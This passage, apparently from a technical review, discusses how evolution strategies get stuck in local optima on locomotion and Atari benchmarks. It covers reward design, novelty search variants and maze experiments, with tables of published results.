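In *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*, Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) found that the bonus also led other forms of ES, including CMA-ES, to produce robots that stood upright without moving. The tendency is therefore not specific to OpenAI-ES or to ranking. Gradient-based methods such as PPO and SAC did not get stuck in this way.

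### The cost of a separate reward for each method

Wong and colleagues removed the bonus for staying upright when training ES but kept it for the gradient-based methods. This adapts the reward to the weaknesses of ES, but the standard reward was already better suited to the gradient-based methods. Using the same reward for every method would not be neutral either, since the PyBullet results suggest that ES would lose the comparison if the bonus were kept and PPO would lose if it were removed.

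Pagliuca and colleagues therefore argue that earlier comparisons may be biased, and that researchers should optimise the reward separately for each class of methods. That takes a lot of work, as the humanoid's six terms show, and the result could depend on how much effort went into each reward. Researchers can at least make the final scores comparable by testing every policy on the same measure, such as distance travelled, even if the training rewards differ.

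Rewards designed for ES are still in use. In the 2026 experiments with mirrored sampling and weight decay, Pagliuca rewarded Hopper only for distance and HalfCheetah for distance minus a penalty for joints at their limits. Even without the bonus, the plain adaptive methods did badly on HalfCheetah.

Potential-based shaping might allow both families of methods to use the same reward. The designer gives every state a value Φ, for example a higher one when the robot is more upright, and rewards each change in that value. Without discounting, these extra rewards add up to

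Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

so the robot gains nothing by holding a posture. If Φ is set to zero at the end of every episode, the total is the same for every policy that starts from the same state. ES uses only the total return, so the extra reward would neither help nor trap it. Methods such as PPO evaluate individual actions and could still learn from the changes along the way.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested this kind of shaping with reinforcement learning on a humanoid robot. The robot learned only slightly faster than with ordinary shaping, but the results depended less on the exact size of the reward terms. Whether this kind of shaping could replace the survival bonus for PPO on Hopper and Walker2D has not been tested.

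## A humanoid caught in a dead end, and novelty as a way out

Removing the bonus for staying upright works because that one term rewards the robot for standing still. A reward for moving forward can also lead the search into a dead end if a wall blocks the way, and then there is no such term to remove. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) built such a course for a simulated humanoid and tested whether ES could get past the wall if it also rewarded policies for ending up somewhere new.

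### The enclosure

The humanoid is the MuJoCo model, and its policy network is the same size as in Lehman and colleagues' robustness tests. The network turns 376 measurements of the body into 17 motor commands. A small three-walled enclosure stands a short distance in front of the starting point, with its open side facing the humanoid. The reward is the distance travelled forward, in the positive x direction, with no bonus for staying upright.

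ES ran ten times, for 800 updates per run, again with σ = 0.02 and 10,000 perturbed networks per update. Overhead plots of the humanoid's final position after each update show that every run got stuck inside the enclosure. The median run's best policy moved the humanoid 5.3 units forward. Other searches using the same network and reward found policies that moved it more than 30 units, so ES failed because of how it searched.

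A deceptive reward traps the humanoid. Its behaviour isn't degenerate, because it attempts the task and walks as far forward as the wall allows.

Every episode begins at the starting point, so the humanoid only has to set off in a different direction and never has to learn to back out of the enclosure. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (Colas, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar course and notes that walking at a 45-degree angle is enough for a high score. If the humanoid can walk 40 units in an episode, that route takes it about 28 units forward.

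ES probably misses this route because it learns to walk straight before it can walk far enough to reach the wall. A beginner that falls after 2 units scores 2 if it walks straight ahead and 1.4 if it walks at 45 degrees. By the time the humanoid reaches the back wall, the perturbed networks all walk in roughly the same direction. Turning by a few degrees leads to the same wall or a side wall, and only a turn wide enough to miss the opening earns a higher score. This explanation is an inference from the layout, because Conti and colleagues did not report the returns of the perturbed networks around a trapped policy.

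### Rewarding what is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. It rewards behaviour for being unlike anything the search has produced before. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they propose ignoring the objective, arguing that following a deceptive objective can prevent a search from reaching it and that the usual remedies don't address this cause.

The method needs a behaviour descriptor, a short summary b(θ) of what the policy with parameters θ did. For the humanoid, Conti and colleagues used the point (x, y) where it was at the end of the episode. They stored earlier descriptors in an archive A. As with POET's courses, the novelty of a policy is its average distance from the k nearest entries:

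N(θ, A) = (1/k) Σ dist(b(θ), bⱼ)

where the sum runs over those k entries and k was 10. In the humanoid experiments, dist was the square of the ordinary straight-line distance.

Each update adds only the updated policy's final position to the archive. Adding those of all 10,000 perturbed networks would enlarge the archive and slow down the search for neighbours. The archive stays fixed while ES scores the perturbed networks, so novelty is an ordinary objective within each update.

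Between updates, however, the objective changes. If a policy finishes in the same corner ten times, its ten nearest neighbours all lie there, and the novelty of that corner drops to almost zero. A search that follows novelty therefore can't stay in one place for long. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen's *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* reports an argument from earlier work that, without an archive, the search might cycle between the same few regions.

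For a small example, let the archive hold the positions (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0), (5, 0) and (5, 1), and let k be 2. The back wall stands just beyond x = 5. ES tries four perturbed networks:

| Walker | Final position | Reward | Novelty | Weight in ES | Weight in NS-ES | Weight in NSR-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the back wall | (5, −1) | 5 | 2.5 | +1/2 | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| B, outside the enclosure | (2, 4) | 2 | 17 | −1/6 | +1/2 | +1/6 |
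| C, falls early | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | −1/2 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| D, falls inside | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/6 |

Walker A's nearest neighbours are (5, 0) and (5, 1), at squared distances of 1 and 4, so its novelty is 2.5. Walker B's nearest neighbours are (1, 0) and (3, 0), both at a squared distance of 17. The last three columns give each perturbation's weight in the update when the scores are ranked.

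Plain ES gives B a negative weight, so it moves the parameters away from the one walker that missed the enclosure.

### Three ways to use novelty

Conti and colleagues tested three algorithms. NS-ES replaces the return with novelty and otherwise leaves ES unchanged:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ N(θ + σεᵢ, A) εᵢ

Novelty-search ES (NS-ES) ignores the reward during training, except to identify the policy with the highest return so far, which it outputs at the end. Conti and colleagues chose plain ES's final policy the same way to make the comparison fair.

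NSR-ES gives each perturbation the average of its return and its novelty:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ ½ [F(θ + σεᵢ) + N(θ + σεᵢ, A)] εᵢ

Returns and novelties can have very different scales, so NSR-ES ranks each separately before averaging. In the example, B's weight becomes positive, but A's is still the highest.

The idea of adding the two scores is older. Cuccu and Gomez proposed it in 2011, as Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, recount. They rescaled the return and the novelty so that each ran from 0 for the worst individual in the population to 1 for the best, then combined them:

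score = (1 − ρ) · return + ρ · novelty

where ρ sets the share of novelty. On a deceptive task in which robots had to push a box, the combination did better than either score alone.

Rescaling and ranking can put different walkers first. With ρ = 0.5, the rescaled scores in the example are 0.55 for A and 0.63 for B. B now comes first because rescaling preserves the size of its lead in novelty.

NSRA-ES, the third algorithm, changes the balance during the run:

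θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ [w F(θ + σεᵢ) + (1 − w) N(θ + σεᵢ, A)] εᵢ

The weight w starts at 1, so the first updates follow the return alone. Whenever 50 updates pass without a new best return, w falls by 0.05. Each new best return raises it by 0.05, up to the maximum of 1. The search therefore shifts towards novelty when it stalls and back towards the return when it makes progress. In the example, B overtakes A once w falls below one third.

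This schedule lowers w slowly, at most 16 times in 800 updates, so w never dropped below 0.2 on the course with the enclosure, and the return always kept some influence.

The pseudocode for NSRA-ES in the supplement multiplies novelty by w and the return by 1 − w, the reverse of the formula in the main text. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would start with novelty alone. The supplement's written description agrees with the main text.

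### Five policies with one archive

All three algorithms train five policies, which start from different random parameters and share one archive. Each update changes only one of them. The algorithm draws it at random, with a probability proportional to its novelty:

P(m) = N(θᵐ, A) / Σ N(θʲ, A)

where the sum runs over the five policies. When some of them get stuck in the enclosure, they fill that part of the archive and make it less novel for the rest. A policy that finds a way around then has a high novelty, so it receives more of the updates.

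Squaring the distance strengthens this effect. Suppose four trapped policies each lie 1 unit from their neighbours in the archive, and a fifth, outside the enclosure, lies 5 units from its own. With squared distances their novelties are 1 and 25, and the fifth policy receives 25 of every 29 updates, or 86 per cent. With ordinary distances it would receive 56 per cent.

Because the rule does not use the return, a policy that goes in a useless direction is just as likely to receive updates as one that has found the way forward, if both are equally far from earlier positions.

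Conti and colleagues give two reasons for using several policies. Each policy can specialise in one direction, whereas a single network tends to forget how to handle earlier directions when it learns to explore a new one. The search can also pursue several directions at once and later concentrate on the promising ones. However, the policies share the updates, so each gets 160 of 800 on average, while plain ES applies all 800 to one policy.

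### Results with and without the enclosure

Conti and colleagues also ran all four methods on open ground for 600 updates. The reward there included the usual standing bonus and penalties for energy use and hard impacts, but it increased with distance from the start in any direction. The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the best policy's average return. The two columns use different rewards, so scores are comparable only within a column.

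| Method | Open ground | With the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

With the enclosure, NSRA-ES scored significantly higher than NSR-ES and NS-ES, and NSR-ES scored significantly higher than NS-ES and plain ES (p < 0.01 for each comparison, using the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of runs). NS-ES avoided the trap but progressed slowly, because its objective rewarded exploring sideways and backwards as much as forwards.

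NSRA-ES first walked into the enclosure, like plain ES, but escaped after its weight on novelty had grown. Conti and colleagues think it overtook NSR-ES because it could then return to pursuing the reward, while NSR-ES kept giving half the weight to novelty.

On open ground, ES scored significantly higher than NS-ES and NSR-ES (p < 0.05). NSR-ES learned faster than NS-ES, but their final scores did not differ significantly. The final scores of ES and NSRA-ES did not differ significantly either. With ten runs each, a small drop in score from seeking novelty could go undetected, but the medians of ES and NSRA-ES are only about 2 per cent apart.

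NS-ES learned to walk without using the reward. A humanoid that falls early lands near the start, where the archive already holds many positions, so it has to stay on its feet to reach new ones. The total scores may overstate how well it walks, though, because almost 5,000 points could come from the usual bonus for standing. The median NS-ES policy earned only about 1,000 points more than that, compared with about 3,100 for ES.

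### A descriptor that nearly names the solution

On the course with the enclosure, the reward is the x coordinate of the humanoid's final position, and the descriptor is the final position itself. Any increase in the reward therefore also changes the descriptor. Once the archive is full of positions inside the enclosure, the most novel positions the humanoid can reach lie outside it. The experimenters did not specify a direction for the search, but they did choose final position as the measure of novelty.

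A descriptor such as average head height would probably have been far less useful. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptor is aligned with the task and that choosing a descriptor is a way to supply knowledge about the task. They did not compare theirs with others on the humanoid, although they used a much less tailored one when running the same algorithms on Atari games.

Swarm experiments by Gomes and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. Their robots had to share a single charging station, and the reward depended on how many survived and how much energy they kept. With a descriptor containing only these two quantities, novelty search scored consistently high over 30 runs. When the descriptor also included the robots' speed and their distance from the station, scores fell significantly, because the search could now easily produce novelty by varying speed and distance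 while at most one robot survived.

Adding the return to the novelty score, as Cuccu and Gomez had done, recovered most of the lost performance. With the larger descriptor, the combined score did significantly better than novelty alone, and with the smaller one it did about equally well. A reward term can therefore make up for a descriptor that includes irrelevant quantities.

Following the reward alone failed in 10 of the 30 runs on this task, never producing a swarm in which even one robot consistently survived. In some failures, the robots barely moved until their batteries ran out, because moving slowly saved energy and let them survive slightly longer. This is the same kind of degenerate behaviour as a walker that freezes, although Gomes and colleagues used not ES but a genetic algorithm that also changed the structure of the networks.

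### Keeping the best policy of every kind

When a single score combines novelty and return, the update may follow neither if the two favor opposite directions. Colas and colleagues instead alternate between them. Their method, ME-ES, combines ES with MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that collects many policies, each behaving differently and performing well for its type of behavior.

MAP-Elites divides the space of behaviour descriptors into cells and keeps the best policy found so far in each one. A new policy enters the map if its cell is empty or if it outscores the policy already there, so a low-scoring policy can survive if its behaviour is unusual.

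ME-ES repeats the following steps:

1. Choose whether to explore or exploit.
2. Pick a policy from the map. For exploring, it comes from one of the five most novel cells. For exploiting, it comes half the time from the two best cells and half the time from the two best among the five most recently updated.
3. Improve a copy with ten ES updates, which follow novelty when exploring and return when exploiting.
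4. After each update, test the policy over 30 episodes and offer it to the map.

Colas and colleagues compared this version with an explore-only version, an exploit-only version, and the three algorithms of Conti and colleagues. They used two courses. In one, a humanoid faced a U-shaped wall on an open plane. In the other, the four-legged Ant had to get through a walled maze where the direct line to the goal led into a dead end. On both courses, the descriptor was the agent's final position. They ran each method five times per course.

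| Method | Humanoid and wall | Ant in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| ME-ES, exploiting only | Stuck | Stuck |
| ME-ES, exploring only | Got past the wall, low score | Escaped |
| ME-ES, alternating | Escaped, high score | Escaped |
| NS-ES | Got past the wall, low score | Escaped |
| NSR-ES | Escaped, high score | Stuck |
| NSRA-ES | Escaped, high score | Escaped |

Searching for novelty alone worked poorly for the humanoid because an open plane has endless new positions, most of them useless. In the maze, the outer walls limit where the Ant can go, so a search for new positions eventually reaches the goal.

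NSR-ES succeeded with the humanoid but failed with the Ant. The humanoid can get around its wall while still moving forward, so novelty and reward partly agree. The Ant has to make several turns, avoid two traps, and move away from the goal for part of the route. Colas and colleagues attribute the failure to averaging novelty and reward when the two conflict.

NSRA-ES escaped from both with a faster schedule. Colas and colleagues found the original too slow, since w needs at least 1,000 updates to fall from 1 to 0. They started w at 0.5 and adjusted it every 20 updates, so that it could reach 0 in 200 updates. In the maze, w fell to 0 in some runs and stayed there, so the search selected only for novelty and not for reaching the goal. Alternating avoids this because half of the ES phases always follow the return.

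A further experiment on the Ant supports the point about descriptors. ME-ES built a map of gaits, using the share of time that each of the four feet touched the ground as the descriptor. Colas and colleagues then disabled one or two joints and searched the map for a policy that still worked. Maps from the version that only explores yielded scores of around 1,000, the score an Ant earns by standing still. The Ant must move to reach a new final position, but it can vary its foot contact without travelling, so novelty alone did not reward travel. The two versions that also followed the return recovered a moving gait in every case of damage.

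### Whether novelty or the population does the work

Plain ES trained one policy on the enclosure course, while the other three methods trained five and added novelty. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of these two changes. Five policies with different starting points might have escaped without novelty if one had happened to walk at an angle. NSRA-ES makes the effects harder to separate because it uses novelty to choose which policy to update even while w is 1. Running ES with five policies and no novelty, and NS-ES with one policy, would separate them.

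In later experiments similar to these, the exploit-only version of ME-ES got stuck on both courses. It keeps a map of different policies but never follows novelty in its updates, so storing varied policies was not enough. This was not a neutral test, however, because this version mostly returns to the highest-scoring policies, which near a trap are the trapped ones.

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, placed a wall between a moving point and its goal. They gave plain ES five policies too, and the median run over ten seeds still ended at the wall. NSR-ES also failed, even though it had both a population and novelty. Its descriptor was the list of actions a policy would choose in 20 sampled situations, rather than the final position. This suggests that part of NSR-ES's success with the humanoid came from using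 final position as the descriptor, although the two studies also differed in other settings.

Their own method, DvD, solved the task with all ten seeds, using the same action-based descriptor. It updates all five policies together and measures how varied the whole group is. For every pair of policies it computes a similarity k, which is 1 if they choose the same actions and approaches 0 as their choices diverge. It arranges these similarities in a matrix and takes the determinant. For two policies the determinant is

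1 − k²

which is 0 when they behave identically and close to 1 when they behave very differently. In a larger group, the determinant is 0 if any two policies are identical, however far the others are from them. An average distance, by contrast, can be large even when the group consists of two clusters of near-copies. DvD also adjusts the weight on diversity during training, according to whether the reward has been improving.

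The same study found that NSR-ES failed to learn four ordinary control tasks that had no deliberate trap. It often did well at first, but its search for novelty then led it away from good behaviour. DvD did nearly as well as plain ES on these tasks, except on Walker2D, where it did better. Its median score there was about 1,900, nearly twice what standing still earns. Rewarding diversity therefore helped the search escape the local optimum of standing still, even with the survival bonus in place.

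Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) provide further evidence from a method that trains a single policy. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, they reward each perturbed policy for behaving differently from the current one. They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of behaviours into the other. They tested the method on a moving point and a four-legged robot, each with a barrier between it and the goal. Over five seeds, only this method reached the goal on both tasks. NSR-ES failed on at least one, and plain ES did not even learn to make the four-legged robot walk forward.

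A population was therefore not necessary on these two tasks, and it was not enough in the experiments with the point and with ME-ES. Novelty is thus the more likely reason the humanoid escaped, though none of these studies repeated the enclosure experiment with only a population or only novelty.

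## Atari games in which one safe routine is repeated

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at fish and other targets, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. When Conti and colleagues trained a network on the game with plain ES, the submarine went to the bottom, shot fish and never surfaced. The score stopped rising early, and the median over five runs was 960.

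ES scored very low on Seaquest. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for the game as 68.4 for random play and 42,054.7 for a professional human player, so ES covered about 2 per cent of the distance between them. The Atari results in this section are no longer current. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports a median of about four times the human level over 56 games, although Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, found that leading agents still struggle on ten especially hard games and that none earns a positive return in Pitfall!.

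### Why the submarine stays down

Conti and colleagues explain that surfacing means giving up reward for a while in exchange for much more later. ES can handle this delay because it uses only the total return of an episode, and a network that surfaced and then went back to shooting would have a higher total. The obstacle is that an incomplete version of the manoeuvre loses points and gains nothing.

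Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a submarine starts at the bottom with 60 seconds of air, earns 4 points a second there, and takes 10 seconds to go up or down.

| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Stays at the bottom until the air runs out | 240 |
| Leaves 10 seconds early but stops short of the surface | 200 |
| Reaches the surface and stays there | 200 |
| Surfaces once, dives again and shoots until the air runs out | 400 |

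The two incomplete versions rank below staying down, so they push the search away from rising at all. Only the whole sequence scores higher than staying down, and it requires the network to detect on the screen that the oxygen is low, rise, and then dive again. A small random change to the weights is more likely to make the submarine drift upwards constantly.

### What novelty changed

Conti and colleagues ran their three novelty algorithms on the same game. With NS-ES, which ignores the reward, the submarine learned to come up for air in all five runs, but the median score was only 1,044.5. NSR-ES, which weights reward and novelty equally, also learned to surface and was better at hitting enemies, with a median score of 2,329.7. Both algorithms scored significantly higher than plain ES.

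On Seaquest, NSRA-ES, which follows the reward until progress stalls, ended with a score of 960, like plain ES. Training lasted 200 updates, and the reward's weight w could fall only once every 50, so it never dropped below 0.8. The reward therefore always counted at least four times as much as novelty. When the researchers let w change every 10 updates, NSRA-ES escaped the local optimum and did about as well as NSR-ES.

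The behaviour descriptor records the console's memory at every time step of the episode. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which hold everything the game keeps track of, such as the positions of the player and the enemies. The distance between two episodes is the sum of the straight-line distances between their memory states at each step. The policy receives only the screen, so the finished player does not need access to the memory.

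This measure favours long episodes. If one episode ends before the other, the program repeats the shorter episode's last memory state until the lengths match, and every extra step adds to the distance. Conti and colleagues acknowledged this bias but kept it because it helped.

In Seaquest, the bias toward longer episodes may explain much of the escape. A submarine that comes up for air stays in the game longer, which raises its novelty even if it does nothing else unusual. A simple reward for lasting longer might therefore have had a similar effect. Such a reward made simulated walkers stand still, but a submarine in Seaquest has to surface to survive. Rerunning NS-ES with distances divided by episode length would show how much of the escape came from length alone.

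### The same routine under other settings

Salimans and colleagues reported 1,390 points on Seaquest with OpenAI-ES. According to Conti and colleagues, that team's settings did not lead to this trap. The score alone does not show this, because submarines trained with NS-ES surfaced but scored lower.

In *Back to Basics*, Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter saw the routine again with a simpler method. Their canonical ES, which dates from the 1970s, tests 798 perturbed networks, keeps the best 50 and moves the centre to a weighted average of those:

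θ ← θ + σ Σ wⱼ εⱼ

where wⱼ is largest for the best network and the sum runs over the 50. They compared it with their own version of OpenAI-ES on eight games, with three runs per game. In most Seaquest runs the submarine dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and died when the oxygen ran out.

| Seaquest score after five hours | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES, their version | 1,424 | 1,040 | 960 |
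| Canonical ES | 2,850 | 1,203 | 947 |

The failure of canonical ES helps narrow down the cause. In OpenAI-ES, low-ranking networks have negative weights, so failed attempts to surface push the search away from surfacing. Canonical ES discards all networks below the best 50, so failed attempts don't have this effect. If four of the 798 networks had surfaced and taken the first four places, they would have supplied 26 per cent of the total weight. Most runs still got stuck, so successful attempts were probably very rare among the perturbed networks.

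The search found a similar routine in Enduro, a racing game. The car stayed in the middle of the road and accelerated, occasionally hitting a rival in front and bouncing back. The six runs averaged between 58 and 115 points after five hours. DQN, a method that learns to predict the value of each action, scores 476 in Salimans and colleagues' comparison table. Chrabaszcz and colleagues believe the search gets stuck on both routines because they are easy to reach, need no complex behaviour, and score far more than random policies.

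Both methods often plateaued for long periods, but some runs improved afterwards. Canonical ES improved significantly between the first and fifth hours in 16 of its 24 runs. Without any reward for novelty, its best Seaquest run rose from 1,307 to 2,850, which is above the median that Conti and colleagues obtained with NSR-ES.

It is unclear which settings made the difference for Salimans and colleagues. One known difference is the limit on episode length, which they adjusted during training, for example to twice the average length. Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept it at 25,000 steps and think this is the main reason their OpenAI-ES scores differ from the original ones, with effects that vary by game. On Seaquest, a limit of twice the average length would cap what a submarine could gain by surfacing repeatedly, so it is not an obvious way to escape the local optimum.

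### Twelve games, five of them marked as stuck

Conti and colleagues tested all four algorithms on 12 games. Plain ES had converged prematurely on five of them in preliminary experiments, and the table lists those five first. Every score is the median of five runs. The last column gives published scores for DQN, which trained on about a tenth as many frames but took much longer.

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES | DQN |
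|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 | 906.4 | 10,564 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 31 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 | 1,000 |
| Qbert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 | 11,241 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 | 4,163 |
| Alien | 3,283.8 | 1,124.5 | 2,186.2 | 4,846.4 | 2,404 |
| Amidar | 322.2 | 134.7 | 255.8 | 305.0 | 924 |
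| Bank Heist | 140.0 | 50.0 | 130.0 | 152.9 | 455 |
| Gravitar | 1,129.4 | 527.5 | 732.9 | 1,140.9 | 366 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,498.0 | 2,252.2 | 3,495.2 | 5,171.0 | 2,674 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885.0 | 1,761.9 | 6,723.3 | 7,303.3 | 4,806 |

NSR-ES scored higher than plain ES on all five of the marked games. Of the other seven, it scored lower on six and tied on one, where both scored zero. This would be expected if novelty helps where the reward misleads the search and wastes effort elsewhere. NS-ES did better than plain ES only on Qbert and Seaquest. NSRA-ES lost less where novelty was unnecessary. It beat plain ES on eight games and scored lower on Amidar and Zaxxon.

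The gains on the marked games differ greatly in size. On Frostbite, NSR-ES scored eight times as much as plain ES and three times as much as DQN. On Beam Rider it gained only 5 points, too few to count as an escape from a local optimum when DQN scored more than 10,000. The gain on Qbert does not count as an escape either, because the best of the four algorithms reached only an eighth of DQN's score. On Freeway there was little to escape from, because plain ES had already passed the human reference score of 29.6.

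Training on some of these games may also have been less stuck than it looked. Conti and colleagues trained for 150 to 300 updates, depending on the game. In *Back to Basics*, three five-hour runs of OpenAI-ES without novelty scored 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300 on Qbert, and three more scored 4,617, 1,306 and 714 on Beam Rider. The two papers used different networks and other settings, so their scores are not strictly comparable. But within *Back to Basics*, runs with the same settings sometimes stopped improving early and sometimes did not, which makes extra runs and longer training serious alternatives to novelty on these two games.

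The memory descriptor was not enough in Montezuma's Revenge, where even NS-ES, which searched only for unfamiliar memory states, never scored a point. One possible reason is that memory also changes through things the player does not control, so a policy can be novel without going anywhere new. Lintunen and Machado describe the same danger for their own exploration method, in which an agent could be rewarded for changes it did not cause, such as a countdown timer or passing traffic. Their agent therefore learns screen features that help predict its own actions, and uses them to decide what to explore. It did better on Montezuma's Revenge than the other agents they tested.

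### A player parked in one spot

Repeating one routine can also be the best strategy. On Qbert, canonical ES found a loop in which the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player collects the points for the kill, and because of a bug the game does not deduct a life, so the loop can go on indefinitely. A second bug makes the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly when the player finishes the first level in a particular way. One run averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, but scores varied widely with the start of the game (standard deviation 433,050).

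Milano and Nolfi found a clearer case in which the same habit had opposite results. They trained OpenAI-ES and PPO ten times each on 21 games. PPO did significantly better on eight and ES on six, with no significant difference on the other seven. In both Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and Centipede, where the player shoots from near the bottom of the screen, ES moved the player to a particular spot and kept it there for most of the game, while PPO's players moved around.

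The first two rows of the next table are Milano and Nolfi's averages. The other rows come from Salimans and colleagues' comparison table, which includes HyperNEAT, another evolutionary method.

| Method | Breakout | Centipede |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-ES | 30 | 26,047 |
| PPO | 350 | 4,182 |
| OpenAI-ES, original 2017 results | 9.5 | 7,784 |
| HyperNEAT | 2.8 | 25,275 |
| DQN | 304 | 3,773 |
| A3C | 552 | 3,307 |

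In both sets of results, the evolutionary methods did badly on Breakout and well on Centipede, while the other methods did the reverse. The scores cannot be used to tell whether the players in the older experiments also stayed in one place, but the agreement makes it less likely that Milano and Nolfi's result is due only to their choice of settings.

A score of 30 on Breakout roughly matches the human reference of 30.5, but it counts as a failure because much better play was possible, occasionally even with ES. The best canonical ES run opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, which earns many points at once. That policy averaged 106 points but was fragile, and it often lost quickly when the game started slightly differently.

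### Why noise in the actions rules out simple routines

Milano and Nolfi attribute the contrast to the kind of policy each method can use. A policy trained with ES is deterministic or nearly deterministic, so it can rely on what they call a minimal solution, a behaviour that follows a few simple rules, such as going to one place and staying there. PPO chooses its actions partly at random during training, which disrupts any routine that depends on an exact position.

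If one decision in 20 is a random step to the left or right, a player that otherwise stands still makes about 50 such steps in 1,000 decisions. They partly cancel out, but the player typically ends up about √50, or 7, steps from where it started. To keep the player in place, the policy would have to use the player's position to correct for the drift. In Breakout, PPO learns to intercept the ball from different positions, which is harder to learn but scores far more points.

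In Centipede, ES beats PPO because it can use a routine that PPO cannot reach. In Breakout, the same kind of routine, keeping the paddle in one spot, is a local optimum. A paddle that moves away without being able to follow the ball will probably miss it, so the first changes towards better play lower the return.

PPO may also lead on Breakout because it estimates the value of individual actions and can learn from each missed ball, whereas ES uses only the final score. That would not explain why PPO loses so heavily on Centipede, while the account based on minimal solutions covers both games. Milano and Nolfi also apply that account to most of the other games, attributing ES's advantage on Gravitar, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Freeway to simple strategies that PPO did not find. On Venture, they attribute its advantage to the long delay between the right action and its reward, which affects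 ES less.

A simple strategy can outscore PPO and still be a poor one. On Frostbite, ES averaged 1,268 and PPO 292 in one set of experiments, but NSR-ES reached 2,979 in separate experiments by Conti and colleagues.

### Adding noise to the actions in ES

If ES gets stuck because its policies are too predictable, adding noise to their actions should help. Milano and Nolfi did not test this on Atari. On their simulated robots, ES tolerated only tiny disturbances, so it can't simply use the same noise as PPO.

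An Atari player chooses among buttons, so a disturbance either changes the button or has no effect, and the experimenter can control only how often the button changes. If Milano and Nolfi's account is right, occasional random button presses during training would raise ES's score on Breakout and lower it on Centipede. The presses would also make each network's return depend more on luck, so ES would need more episodes to rank the networks reliably.

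The type of noise also matters. Many Atari experiments, including those of Lintunen and Machado, use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This disrupts a memorised sequence of moves but hardly affects a player that is standing still, because the repeated action is also "do nothing".

Another option is to disturb the player only when it has stopped scoring. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a Breakout player that escaped a safe routine this way. An AI coding agent wrote and revised the player, an ordinary program that used no neural network or ES. At 387 points, the program returned every ball, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. After inspecting the replay, the coding agent added a rule that made the program aim to meet the ball slightly off-centre after a long time without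 reward. This broke the cycle and raised the score to 507. Further changes to the program raised it to 864, the highest possible score.

A similar trigger in ES training could make the agent press random buttons after a long stretch without reward. It would not interrupt the Centipede routine, because that routine keeps earning points. It would also have little effect in Seaquest, where the submarine keeps scoring by hitting fish until its air runs out.

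## Deceptive mazes and measures of behaviour learned from data

Rewarding novelty taught the submarine in Seaquest to surface, but agents trained this way never earned a point in Montezuma's Revenge. Mazes make it easier to see what such success depends on, because the traps are visible on a map and researchers can change only the measure of behaviour. Most maze experiments use genetic algorithms, which keep and mutate individual networks, whereas ES moves the centre of a single distribution of networks, so their findings may not apply to ES.

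### A robot rewarded for getting closer

Lehman and Stanley trained a simulated robot that had six rangefinders to measure the distance to the walls and four sensors to indicate the rough direction of the goal. The reward depended only on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends brought the robot close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it.

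The optimiser was NEAT, a genetic algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections. It selected networks by reward, by the novelty of their final position, or at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Selection by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
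| Reward | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | not reported | 4 |

Selecting for reward helped in the medium maze, though it was slower than selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, it did no better than random selection.

### The same maze in pixels

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the hard maze for a network with over four million parameters. The network receives an 84 by 84 pixel image of the maze from above, together with the three previous frames, and controls the robot's speed and rotation for 400 time steps.

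Their genetic algorithm tested 20,000 mutated networks per generation and used the best 61 as parents for the next. It found the goal when it selected for novel final positions, but when it selected for reward, it ended in Trap 2, a dead end near the goal. DQN also stopped there, and A2C, a policy-gradient method, got stuck elsewhere.

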